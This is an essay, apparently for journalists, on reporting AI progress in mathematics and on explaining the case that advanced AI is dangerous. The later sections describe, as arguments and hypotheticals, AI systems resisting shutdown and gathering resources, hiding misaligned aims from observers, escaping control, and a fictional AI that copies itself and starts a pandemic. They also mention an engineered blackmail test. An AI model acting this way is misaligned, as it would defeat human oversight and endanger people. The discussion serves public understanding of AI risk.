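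The Fourier transform of a list of n numbers has n outputs, and each depends on every number in the list, so calculating them one by one takes about n × n steps. In 1965 James Cooley and John Tukey published a shortcut, the fast Fourier transform (FFT). It splits the list into its even-numbered and odd-numbered entries, transforms each half, and combines the results in about n steps. It transforms each half the same way, splitting again until only single numbers are left. The number of times you can halve n before you reach 1 is the base-2 logarithm of n, written log n. Each round of combining takes about n steps, so the whole calculation takes about n log n steps.

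Take n = 2^20, which is a little over a million. Then log n is 20 and its square root is about 4.5.

| Method | Growth formula | Formula's value at n = 2^20 |
|---|---|---|
| Each output separately | n² | 1.1 trillion |
| FFT, 1965 | n log n | 21 million |
| OpenAI, October 2026 | n (log n)^(1 − 10⁻¹³) | 21 million |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | n √(log n) | 4.7 million |

The October result lowered the exponent of the logarithm from 1 to 0.9999999999999. At a million entries, that reduces the formula's value by less than a hundred-thousandth of a step. The value would be half that of the FFT's formula only if the logarithm of n were a number about three trillion digits long. But many researchers had believed n log n was the best possible, and the result proved them wrong.

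On 24 November OpenAI settled how far the improvement can go. Its researchers proved that, in the standard theoretical model, the transform needs at least a constant times n √(log n) operations, and that very slightly more is enough. Maier writes that half of the logarithmic factor is necessary. A hurried reader might take that to mean half the steps, but it means that the exponent of log n falls from 1 to 1/2.

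The last row of the table still doesn't guarantee faster software, because the formulas describe growth and leave out constant factors. OpenAI's paper gives no constants for the faster method, so 1,000 here is a made-up example. If the new method needed 1,000 × n √(log n) steps and the FFT needed exactly n log n, the new method would be more than 200 times slower at a million entries. It would catch up only when n had about 300,000 digits, which is far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. The theoretical model also counts only arithmetic operations, while real programs spend most of their time moving data in and out of memory. Maier calculates that, ignoring constants, even a perfect implementation could save at most a factor of four to five at a million entries, and he expects scanners and audio software to keep using the FFT.

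*What AI math is like* (Vitalik, 2026) calls most of the autumn's AI-discovered algorithms "galactic", computer scientists' term for methods that outperform others only on absurdly large inputs. It also notes that some are not galactic, so a reporter can't dismiss them all because of the Fourier example.

The headlines varied widely. The title of Cook (2026), *Faster Fourier Transform*, is true for a theorist but would mislead an engineer who read no further. In a few sentences, Cook calls the result amazing and "of absolutely no practical value, for now", which is about as good as a short explanation gets. Futurism's headlines on the October release were about furious mathematicians and "math slop". Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, later described the same proofs as incomprehensible and impractically long. The mathematicians'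 anger was real news, but a reader who saw only those headlines wouldn't have learned anything the models had proved.

Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, called 6 October one of the biggest days in mathematical history. The post describes the Fourier and multiplication results as breaking a barrier from the 1960s, then gives the new running time, "give or take some 9's". Specialists get the joke about the row of nines in the exponent. A reporter who repeated the barrier claim without the exponent would have written an exciting but badly misleading sentence.

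Maier's piece is the better model for a general reporter because it has separate passages on the theoretical model, the checks and the practical effect. However, "OpenAI Claims" in its title is more cautious than it needs to be. "Proves" would have been the right verb, because the November proof comes with code that a computer can check, and Maier describes how a blogger called Ikesan rebuilt and checked it within a day, in about four hours on one Apple computer. Ikesan also gave the checker a false version of the theorem, with an exponent of one third, and the checker rejected it.

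### What a benchmark score tells readers

Mathematical theorems are unusual among AI results because someone can check them completely. Most capability claims rest on benchmark scores, and mathematics has a famous one of those too. FrontierMath is a set of original problems from the research group Epoch AI, and Tier 4 holds the hardest, at the level of research. The best model scored about 5% when the tier appeared in July 2025. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

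The two numbers are strong evidence of a change in capability. Professional mathematicians wrote the problems to be hard for machines and kept most of them unpublished, so a model could not have just memorised them. In fourteen months the best systems went from failing almost all of the problems to solving almost all of them, a rise too large to be explained by a lucky run or more lenient scoring.

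The 97.6% figure is the share of problems the model solved in one set. It doesn't measure how much of mathematics the model can do, or how often it would answer a reader's questions correctly. FrontierMath problems have definite answers, usually numbers, which a program checks. The score therefore shows that the model reached the right answers, but not whether its reasoning would make a valid proof. It also doesn't show whether the model can pick a question worth asking, because Epoch's mathematicians picked the questions.

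The September score was for a revised version of the tier, so a careful reporter comparing scores over time would mention the revision and still report the rise. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem in the tier that no AI had yet solved. Each problem had then been solved by at least one model at some time, which is easy to confuse with one model solving every problem in a single test.

OpenAI paid for much of FrontierMath's development and could see many of the problems, although Epoch held some back for testing. The most useful follow-up question about an OpenAI score is therefore how the model did on the problems OpenAI had never seen.

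Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning scores near the top can no longer separate good models from better ones. QbitAI presented this in its headline as the fall of the "last" wall. Within three weeks, OpenAI had published hundreds of results on questions whose answers nobody knew. Benchmarks with answer keys cannot measure progress on such questions.

### Explaining a proof that nobody has read

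On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He released 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, but no paper. Reporters had to explain a 167-year-old conjecture to people who had never heard of it, along with a proof that no person had followed from start to finish.

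The Riemann hypothesis is usually stated as the claim that all the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, apart from some uninteresting ones, lie on one line. That is correct but means nothing to most readers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) instead uses an equivalent version about prime numbers. If each whole number x above 1 had a chance of 1/ln(x) of being prime, where ln is the natural logarithm, adding up those chances would give an estimate of how many primes there are up to any limit. Below one million, the estimate is about 78,630 and the true count is 78,498, an error of about 130. According to the Riemann hypothesis, the error never grows much faster than the square root of the limit, which is 1,000 in this case.

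MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) opens without a formula. Readers picture themselves counting upwards and circling each prime, and notice that the circles thin out but never settle into a pattern. The article then introduces Riemann's conjecture as a limit on how irregular the circles can be. This version leaves out the size of the limit, but a reader who has forgotten logarithms can follow it.

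The proof couldn't be explained this way, so the better stories explained how it was checked. Lean breaks an argument into steps so small that a fairly short program can test each one against fixed rules of logic. If every step passes, the conclusion follows, even if nobody understands the proof. People can therefore trust the result without reading all 17 million lines, but they do need to read the statement at the end, because a valid proof may prove something other than the advertised theorem.

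Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), written eight days before Alpöge's announcement, is a guide to claims that Lean has checked a proof. theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes its passage on the 290 theorems in OpenAI's October release that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one of these, the paper claimed to settle a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the headline theorem in the code was only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main theorem in these cases, but a reporter who wrote that Lean had checked the paper would have been wrong. OpenAI has also retracted three papers, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error.

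The Riemann proof passed all the tests in the Xena guide within a day. The volunteers who maintain Lean's library of mathematics reported the results in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts had vetted the statement, dozens of people had compiled the code, and two independent tools had confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement. Several separately written checking programs then accepted the proof, including two that come with mathematical proofs that they cannot accept a false one. The communities declared "full confidence" in the result.

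Some reporters kept hedging after the proof had been confirmed, which also misinforms readers. "Claim" was the right word on 20 November. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gave a good reason for caution: people announce proofs of the hypothesis every year, and almost all are wrong. The checks were complete a day later. The Guardian reported that experts said the claim "checks out", and Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) repeats the line. But TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) kept "may" in its headline two days after the certification. As late as 4 December, Forshaw (2026), in *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?*, appeared with "proof" in the headline and "claim to have solved" in the summary beneath it.

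One article reported a joke as fact. Alpöge wrote in the announcement that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages and was too long to post. Voss (2026), in *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Riemann Hypothesis Proof Using Claude*, repeated the number without a caveat and applied it to the Lean code. Three days after the announcement, Alpöge admitted that the figure was a joke, and Landymore put the real length at 60,000 pages. Reporters could instead have given the number of lines of code, which anyone could count.

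Landymore's headline, that human mathematicians can't understand the proof, is fair. In its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Association for Human Mathematics goes further, objecting that nobody can take responsibility for such a document, that no mathematician can confirm with full certainty that it is correct, and that AI companies use these milestones as publicity for the superintelligence they want to build. The objection about correctness was out of date within hours of publication, unless "full certainty" means a standard that no proof has ever met. The point about understanding still holds, and it matters because mathematicians had assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true and wanted a proof mainly for the ideas in it. Aaronson expects them to need years to reconstruct those ideas for themselves.

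It is harder to say how much of the credit belongs to Claude. MoveTheNeedle.news, summarising Alpöge's account, says that he directed the work, first in an easier setting and then in one that might let two ideas combine, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end. "AI proves Riemann hypothesis" and "Mathematician proves Riemann hypothesis with AI" therefore both leave something out. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) credits both in its title and has a separate section on how much Alpöge mattered.

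The practical effects are modest, at least within number theory. According to Aaronson, AI had already proved a weaker version that keeps the zeros within 3/8 of the line and has most of the same consequences. The larger argument is about what the proof implies for AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the writer on AI risk, called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI, and compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Williams quotes this but also raises the opposite possibility, that a system able to solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding. The proof doesn't show which view is right, because it establishes a capability in a field where a computer can check every step, and most human work can't be checked that way.

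### Errors in both directions

Some stories give AI systems too much credit and others too little. Two episodes from 2025 show how each happens.

Thomas Bloom, a mathematician, runs a website that lists the problems Erdős left behind and marks which are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI executive, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. "Open" on Bloom's site meant only that Bloom didn't know of a solution. Live in the Future recounts that Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation" and Weil deleted it. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, also criticized the post, though both worked for competitors of OpenAI.

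Anyone who had emailed Bloom before repeating the claim would have avoided the mistake. GPT-5 had found existing proofs, which was still worth a story. Old proofs sit in obscure journals under different terminology, and a tool that finds them saves mathematicians from solving the same problem twice. But many people concluded more broadly that AI systems could only retrieve mathematics and never create it. The unit distance result, which OpenAI announced seven months later in May 2026, contradicted that conclusion, and Bloom was one of the mathematicians who signed the companion paper.

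The opposite error began with *The Illusion of Thinking*, a June 2025 paper from Apple by Parshin Shojaee, Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues. They tested reasoning models, which write out their reasoning at length before they answer, on four kinds of puzzle. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The researchers made each puzzle harder by adding pieces, and compared the reasoning models with ordinary versions of the same or similar models.

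On the easiest puzzles, the ordinary models did as well as the reasoning models or better. On medium-difficulty puzzles, the reasoning models did clearly better. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely, which the paper calls an "accuracy collapse". The Guardian put that phrase in its headline, and the psychologist Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of language models, asked whether the paper was a knockout blow. In much of the discussion that followed, people treated the paper as proof that AI models cannot reason.

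The paper doesn't support that, and the middle group of puzzles is evidence against it, since the written working helped there. The hardest puzzles tested endurance as well as reasoning. The models had to list every move, and a single slip counted as failure. A tower of n discs needs 2^n − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten discs and 32,767 for fifteen. The researcher Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that the longest answers would not fit within the models' output limits, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. The models could write a short program to generate the moves when asked for that instead.

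Lawsen's reply doesn't refute the whole paper. Shojaee and colleagues also found that the models wrote less working as they approached the point of collapse, even though they had room for more, which an output limit can't explain. The collapse was a real weakness of early 2025 models on long mechanical tasks. *Rethinking Science in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives the paper proportionate weight, citing it as one of several studies on the limitations of reasoning models, a description that is accurate but makes a dull headline.

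By the end of 2026, reasoning models had disproved Erdős's conjecture, settled the computational complexity of the Fourier transform and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. If none of this counts as real reasoning, the word no longer helps anyone predict what the systems can do. Reporters and commentators repeated OpenAI's claim and the conclusion of Apple's paper without checking the basis for either. They could have checked the first by asking a specialist one question and the second by reading past the abstract.

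### Does the coverage lag behind the technology?

The Apple episode is one piece of evidence for the wider complaint that journalists describe the AI of a year or two ago. In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) describes a "shell game" in which sceptical academics promise to take AI seriously once it does some remarkable thing, then ask for another once it has. Reporters quote such academics, so the same pattern can appear in news coverage.

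Some journalists have admitted that their understanding of AI had fallen behind. One, a reporter with 25 years' experience, began a feature for Quanta Magazine in autumn 2025 expecting AI to have a limited effect on mathematics. The models had seemed unreliable when the reporter occasionally used them, and the reporter was used to industry hype. Months of interviews changed the reporter's mind. This is a good argument for long reporting, and it also helps explain why coverage lags, because most reporters never get months to work on one story.

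Opinion pieces can become outdated even faster. *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026), an essay published that summer on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, said that AI models were "nowhere near as capable as experienced academic mathematicians". It listed Claude's attempt at the Riemann hypothesis among the summer's results. The essay limited its claim to the short term, but the claim held only until autumn.

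Still, experts lagged too. Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated about an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 2050. Forecasters with strong records put the chance that anyone would solve another of the million-dollar problems by the end of 2026 at 10%. A reporter who called the best available experts in October would have heard that the proof was a long way off, and would have been right to print that as their opinion. Even enthusiasts had trouble keeping up. On 25 November, Aaronson (2026) worried in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that earlier posts had failed to convey the scale of events, and wrote that the five-day-old Riemann proof already felt like last week's news.

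So the charge is fair, but believing announcements sooner would be a poor remedy. Reporters who had done that in October 2025 would have wrongly told readers that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. It would be better to date every statement about what AI can't do, and to name the model and the test it failed. Aaronson did this in a September 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, judging that AI "right now" almost certainly couldn't write a whole research paper in Aaronson's field, though it could help an expert who was stuck. AI's abilities had changed within a year, but the statement was still accurate because "right now" limited it to the time of writing.

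## Explaining why some researchers think advanced AI is dangerous

A reporter covering a new capability can look at what the system did. The case that advanced AI is dangerous is about systems nobody has built yet, so the reporter has to explain an argument instead. A short article has room for the conclusion and perhaps one frightening scenario, but rarely for the intermediate steps, which are what informed people disagree about.

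Versions of the argument differ, but nearly all depend on four premises:

1. AI systems may come to exceed humans at most mental tasks.
2. Training does not reliably give a system the aims its developers intend.
3. Many different aims reward gaining resources and avoiding shutdown.
4. A capable enough system with such aims could succeed, even if people tried to stop it.

If all four premises are true, building such systems with anything like today's methods could kill everyone, or leave humanity alive but permanently unable to decide its own future. No premise requires the systems to be conscious or to hate anyone. A sceptic can reject the conclusion by rejecting any one premise, so it helps readers to know which one.

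The best-known popular version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit. They think disaster is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares broke the case into similar parts: how AIs could get smarter, why they would want strange things, and why and how that would kill people.

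### Premise 1: AI systems may exceed humans at most tasks

According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that some AI companies are openly trying to build superintelligence and would profit enormously from it. They also argue that no law of physics requires silicon to stay inferior to brains, and that AI systems may take over much of AI research, which would speed up the rest of it.

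That last possibility is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The British mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965 and called the first ultraintelligent machine "the last invention that man need ever make".

The worry is about what AI companies are trying to build next, though many readers will picture ChatGPT at this point and find the idea of danger silly. *Are you suggesting that ChatGPT could kill us all?*, in the book's online supplement, says the companies treat chatbots as "a pit stop along the way".

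Sceptics object that present training methods can't reach human-level intelligence, let alone exceed it. Specific claims of this kind have become outdated. In 2018 the journalist Kelsey Piper wrote, reasonably at the time, that nobody knew how to design a system that could read a book and retain an understanding of its concepts. Eight years later, a language model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis.

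A narrower objection has held up better. Piper predicted in 2025 that the leading laboratories would build systems that were superintelligent in some areas but not close to it in general. The mathematical results of autumn 2026 fit that forecast as well as they fit Yudkowsky's, because they came from a field where computers can check every step.

Retellings sometimes make this premise look stronger than it is. One article in The Spectator compared a transistor, which can switch a billion times a second, with a human synapse, which fires at most a hundred times, and said that a machine could do a thousand years of human thinking in a month. But a large language model needs billions of arithmetic operations to produce one word, and each operation takes many transistor switches. AI systems may well come to think much faster than people, but nobody can work out how much faster from the speed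 of a transistor.

### Premise 2: Training may not produce the intended aims

Most popular accounts explain this premise with stories about developers who reward the wrong thing. Piper took a good example from a list compiled by Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind. Researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and scored them by how high their feet rose off the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. IEEE Spectrum's *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong* argues from such cases that people can't specify an objective completely and correctly, and that a powerful machine pursuing an incorrect one could do harm on a global scale.

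Yudkowsky and Soares worry more about a different failure, which could happen even if the developers scored exactly the right thing. They compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who reproduced, and it produced brains that enjoy sweet food and sex. Those tastes led to reproduction on the savanna, but once people had technology, they invented junk food and contraception. In *The AI Doomers* (2025), an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, Soares imagined aliens who watched early humans and expected their descendants to compete fiercely for places at sperm banks. Likewise, a network trained to be helpful might acquire aims that produce helpful answers during training and something else later.

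Kraus objects that no engineer supervised evolution, whereas AI developers can pause training, try clever test cases and make changes, and they have to satisfy customers and obey laws. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that developers can only safely test systems too weak to kill them, and that a method that works on those systems may fail on the first one strong enough to do so. Kraus thinks they never show that this change will be sudden. If abilities grow gradually, developers can use each generation of systems to make the next one safer. Much of the dispute between the pessimists and everyone else depends on how quickly abilities will grow, which popular accounts hardly ever mention.

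Piper raised a simpler difficulty in *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, her review of the book for The Argument. A chatbot answers four every time it is asked what two plus two makes, so training does produce reliable behaviour over some wide classes of questions. Yudkowsky thinks giving a superintelligence safe aims is much harder. Piper was unsure whether it was possible both before and after reading the book.

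Developers might also use AI systems to do alignment research, which Kraus calls perhaps the most important reason for optimism. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that any system able to solve alignment would already be too dangerous to trust, and that people couldn't tell its good proposals from its bad ones. Kraus finds it hard to rule out a system that is capable enough to have useful ideas and aligned enough not to murder anyone.

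### Premise 3: Many aims reward resources and survival

Suppose a company gives an AI system the goal of maximising a shipping line's profits over ten years. The system would stop earning if someone switched it off in the second year, and could earn more with extra money and computers. Staying switched on and gaining resources would therefore help it meet its goal, even though nobody asked it to do either. The same would be true if its goal were cancer research. Piper's 2018 article summarises a paper in which the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that almost any goal-driven system would predictably behave this way.

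Advanced AI could be dangerous without being hostile to people. Stephen Hawking compared people in the path of such a system to ants on land that an engineer, who has nothing against ants, plans to flood for a hydroelectric project.

But the premise doesn't apply to every system that pursues an aim. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate what they mean by "wanting" with the chess program Stockfish, which defends its pieces and lays traps as if it wanted to win. Stockfish has never tried to get a faster computer, though, because it searches only through moves on the board. To behave as Omohundro predicted, a system would need aims that extend beyond its current task and the ability to act in the world outside that task.

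Someone might therefore build a superintelligence that answers questions honestly and has no long-term aims. Piper points out that Yudkowsky and Soares assume nobody can do this in the near term but barely argue for it, and she thinks most of the intelligent disagreement with them is about this assumption. Yudkowsky and Soares do reply that training a system to succeed at hard tasks also trains it to pursue goals, and that businesses want agents that work with little supervision. Piper agrees that companies aren't just trying to build a better chatbot. That is a good reason to expect someone to build the riskier kind of system, but it doesn't show that the safer kind is impossible.

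Piper argued in 2018 that people might not turn off a dangerous AI because a smart system could predict that nervous people would do so, and would therefore avoid making them nervous. *Summary*, a digest of a report by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, adds that attempted repairs may only teach a system to avoid detection more carefully. If so, good behaviour is weak evidence of good aims. This premise is awkward for reporters to explain, because critics can fairly complain that believers would treat both good and bad behaviour as consistent with danger. Researchers therefore need other evidence, such as what a model does when it appears to have no observers.

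### Premise 4: A capable system could succeed

Yudkowsky and Soares compare a war between humanity and a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment of 1825 facing a modern army. Piper prefers a comparison with her young children, who are amazed when she works out who took the superglue. They don't realise that glue on the floor and all over a five-year-old's hands shows who did it. She thinks human plans for imprisoning a superintelligence would have similar flaws that the planners couldn't see.

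Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* lists several objections readers are likely to raise. One is that an AI system has no body, but it may not need one, since it could pay or persuade people to act for it. Piper noted in 2025 that some AI agents had already talked people into giving them money and had organised events, though they weren't good at it.

Another objection is that many companies and governments will have powerful AI, so no single system could win. Kraus suggests that billions of capable agents might help people resist a hostile one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that these agents could cooperate with each other and exclude humans, because nobody would know how to align them either. That reply depends on the second premise, so anyone who thinks alignment is fairly easy has no reason to accept it.

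Kraus also argues that intelligence isn't the same as power. In the book's long story, a fictional AI called Sable steals a copy of itself, gets into biology laboratories and starts a pandemic. Someone could stop Sable at each step, with better security or with cheap AI models that monitor what it writes. But in the story nobody does serious safety testing, governments have no meaningful rules, and no one suspects an AI of causing the plague. Kraus finds this implausible in a world with an AI advanced enough to solve the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the hypothesis less than a year after that review, so at least this part of the story is no longer far off.

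People may release the system themselves, so it might not have to break out. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an article in *New Scientist*, describes a hypothetical system with a 99% chance of making its owner phenomenally rich and powerful and a 1% chance of escaping control. Many people might take that risk, since the owner would get the benefits while everyone shared the harm. As more groups become able to build such systems, the least worried group ends up deciding whether to take the risk. Piper doubts that people would follow even a perfect containment plan, given that the United States struggles to keep its best chips from reaching China.

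A broader objection is that people have always predicted the end of the world. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council places AI "doomers" in this tradition, citing a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. That record is a good reason to distrust anyone who names a date, but it doesn't identify a false premise in the argument that AI is dangerous. Past predictions also had to be wrong for anyone to be here to list them.

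### Funding research and stopping development

What people should do about this argument depends on how strongly they accept it, which varies widely. To support spending on AI safety research, someone only needs to think that the danger is possible, that research might reduce it, and that the cost is small compared with the loss. A reader might give the first premise an even chance of being true, and each later premise an even chance if the ones before it are true. The chance that all four are true would then be one in sixteen, or about 6%. That number is made up, but most people would pay for research into a 6% chance of losing everything.

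Even some sceptics support preparing for the risk. Piper's 2018 article quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, who thought an AI uprising was very unlikely and very far off but still wanted people to think about it and design precautions.

Supporters of stopping AI development also have to show that research and oversight won't make the systems safe in time, that waiting for clearer evidence is too dangerous, and that a ban could work in every country able to build the systems. In her review, Piper separates the claims that Yudkowsky and Soares defend at length from two that they mostly assume: that useful superintelligence must have long-term aims, and that waiting for further warning signs would gain nothing. She thinks the weakest part of their case is the claim that a laboratory might accidentally create superintelligence overnight.

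However, people can support a ban without being certain of disaster. Yudkowsky argues that if a plane has an even chance of crashing, you ground it before the engineers run their tests. Piper rejects about half of the book's case but still wants governments to forbid companies to build superintelligence, because she thinks no company has a right to take that risk with other people's lives. How much danger justifies a ban is partly a question about consent, which we can't answer by measuring AI.

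The practical objection to stopping is that whoever stops will lose to someone who doesn't. James Miller, an economist at Smith College, told NPR that each company, and then each country, can reason that a rival will build the technology anyway. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a worldwide treaty, enforced the way countries enforce limits on nuclear weapons. The Last Invention also reported that the proposed ban wouldn't affect self-driving cars, medical research or today's ChatGPT. Headlines tend to omit this qualification, and "Stop AI" describes a much larger demand than "stop the race to superintelligence".

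### Piper's explainer and its two openings

*The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), written by Kelsey Piper for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox, is organised around nine questions. It starts with what AI is and whether a computer could ever be as smart as a person. Piper then explains how AI could wipe people out and, two questions later, why nobody could simply shut it off. This order works because it follows the doubts of newcomers, who won't care whether AI can be shut off until they believe it might be dangerous. The article introduces sceptics in the fourth paragraph and later returns to their disagreements with each other and with the worried researchers.

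The article is weaker when it turns to a scenario. Piper describes an AI system with the goal of estimating some number with high confidence. The system concludes that it needs all the world's computers, and it takes them after driving humanity extinct with a biological weapon. The scenario is only three sentences long and doesn't explain how the system got the weapon or why nobody noticed. Because somebody chose the goal, the story also implies that choosing a better one would have prevented the disaster.

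One surviving version of the article's opening says many researchers believe that advanced AI, if people deploy it carelessly, "could end all life on earth". The other says they believe it "could permanently cut off human civilization from a good future".

The "all life" wording is older. CHAI (2018), the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, announced the article on 21 December 2018, and the blog TheWAY posted a copy with that wording six days later. That copy also says "catastrophic threat" where the version with the good future has "catastrophic danger". ArtsJournal's *Should You Be Afraid Of AI?* (2019) quoted the "danger" phrase on 9 May 2019 and dated the Vox page to the previous day. Piper or an editor therefore probably made both changes in a revision that May, although ArtsJournal's short extract doesn't include the sentence about the good future.

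The change improved the sentence, though it made it less vivid. "All life on earth" includes bacteria, which could easily outlast humanity. The later wording comes close to the definition of existential risk, which covers human extinction and the permanent loss of any chance of a good future. For instance, people might survive under systems they could never overrule. *Summary* compares their position to that of chimpanzees today and calls it "perhaps as bad as extinction".

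Existential risk includes extinction, so it is at least as likely as extinction alone. It is also vaguer, because people disagree about what a good future would be. A reporter who writes "extinction" where a source said "existential" therefore changes the claim and what any attached probability refers to. Reporters can also make the opposite mistake of writing "existential" when a source means extinction. *Extinction from AI*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, says experts mean "extinction" literally, and the 2023 statement by industry leaders and scientists used that word.

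The explainer also became teaching material for one side of the debate. The EA Handbook (2020), an introduction to effective altruism, lists it as a reading on AI risk. Piper quoted two people from CHAI, which headlined its announcement "CHAI Influences Vox Article". Neither fact makes the article wrong, but a reader who found it through the handbook would have encountered it as part of a case for joining the movement.

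### How later accounts handled the argument

In September 2025, NPR broadcast Martin Kaste's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a story about Soares and his new book. Kaste explains the problem of alignment with one clear question: if people built something smarter than themselves, how would they keep it on their side? He then moves from AI improving itself to AI sweeping humans aside as obstacles, without explaining why it would have aims that put humans in the way. He gives more time to how people live with the belief that this could happen. An app developer smiles while giving a 50% chance of doom, and Miller has put off risky brain surgery because superhuman AI may soon either kill everyone or offer a safer treatment.

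The critics in Kaste's story get only a few lines, and most are unnamed. Some think current training methods can't reach human-level intelligence, while others think the doomers are helping to hype the technology. The first objection denies the argument's first premise, while the second is about the effect of making the argument in public and would apply even if the argument were sound. The web version partly makes up for the limited coverage of critics with a reading list that includes a rebuttal of the book and research suggesting that AI wasn't yet speeding up AI development.

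The Last Invention made better use of its 57-minute episode on the doomers. The episode begins with the Extropians, an online community of technological optimists that formed around 1990. Yudkowsky was one of them as a teenager and wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. This history makes it harder to dismiss him as someone who simply fears technology. When Soares and Connor Leahy, who runs the AI company Conjecture, say that developers don't understand their own models, the interviewer asks why that is frightening and not just weird. One guest answers with the example of Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which was calling itself MechaHitler shortly after its developers tried to make it less "woke".

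Grok's behaviour is good evidence that developers lack fine control over their models. It isn't evidence that Grok had a hidden plan, and the guests don't claim it is. But they give a misleading account of expert opinion. They say experts are arguing over whether the chance of AI killing everyone is nearer 95% or 10%, which leaves out the experts who think it is close to zero. The interviewer doesn't challenge this and goes on to ask what lawmakers should do.

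Short articles can include the missing step too. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains recursive self-improvement in a few lines and says the danger arises if the resulting system is misaligned, so readers learn that self-improvement alone isn't the threat.

Reviewers of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* mostly criticised how Yudkowsky and Soares argued. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the case "a daisy chain of thought experiments". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) complained that the book offers parables and analogies instead of evidence. They have a point about the style, but no one can have direct evidence of what a superintelligence would do before it exists. It would be fairer to ask for evidence about each premise separately, and today's systems can provide some about the second premise.

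Reviewers closer to the authors' side were almost as critical. Clara Collier's review, *More Was Possible*, found the book more accessible than their earlier writing but "significantly less coherent". Transformer's *Book Review* found the core arguments fairly intuitive but the book disappointing. Transformer is published by the Tarbell Center, and Kraus, who called the book's thesis unproven, was a Tarbell fellow. Transformer's review and Kraus's are evidence against critics' claim that Tarbell's money buys alarming coverage.

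Yudkowsky and Soares explain in the book's online supplement, in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, that the title doesn't express complete certainty. They mean it as a warning, like one you would give a friend who is about to drink poison. But far more people will see the title than the explanation. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, other safety advocates think moderate language keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI thinks the public is tired of careful phrasing and would respond to a plain warning.

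### The AI Doc and its critics

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary by Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell, reached cinemas in March 2026. Roher is about to become a father and wants to know whether AI will prevent his child from reaching adulthood. According to Nonfics' review, he hears first from people who expect catastrophe, then from people who expect AI to cure disease and end work, and ends up with a view somewhere between theirs.

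Weiss-Blatt (2026), in *The AI Doc's Falsehoods And False Balance*, accuses the film of treating unequal positions as equal. She points out that it features both Fei-Fei Li, a pioneering computer scientist, and Yudkowsky, whom she introduces as a writer of Harry Potter fan fiction. To prove false balance, she would have to show that the evidence overwhelmingly favours one side, but she compares credentials instead. Her comparison also depends on whom she picks. The New York Times' *The A.I. Prompt That Could End the World* contrasts Yoshua Bengio, who loses sleep over AI-designed pathogens, with his frequent collaborator LeCun, who finds talk of existential risk ridiculous. Both are among the most cited scientists in the world, so readers have to judge their reasons rather than their credentials.

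Weiss-Blatt makes a stronger case about what the film left unchallenged, where she identifies three misleading claims. One presents blackmail as something the model did on its own, although researchers had heavily engineered the test. Another, which is unrelated to any of the four premises, is Karen Hao's warning that data centres could leave people without drinking water. Weiss-Blatt answers it with figures from Maricopa County in Arizona, where golf courses used about 29 billion gallons in a year and data centres used 905 million.

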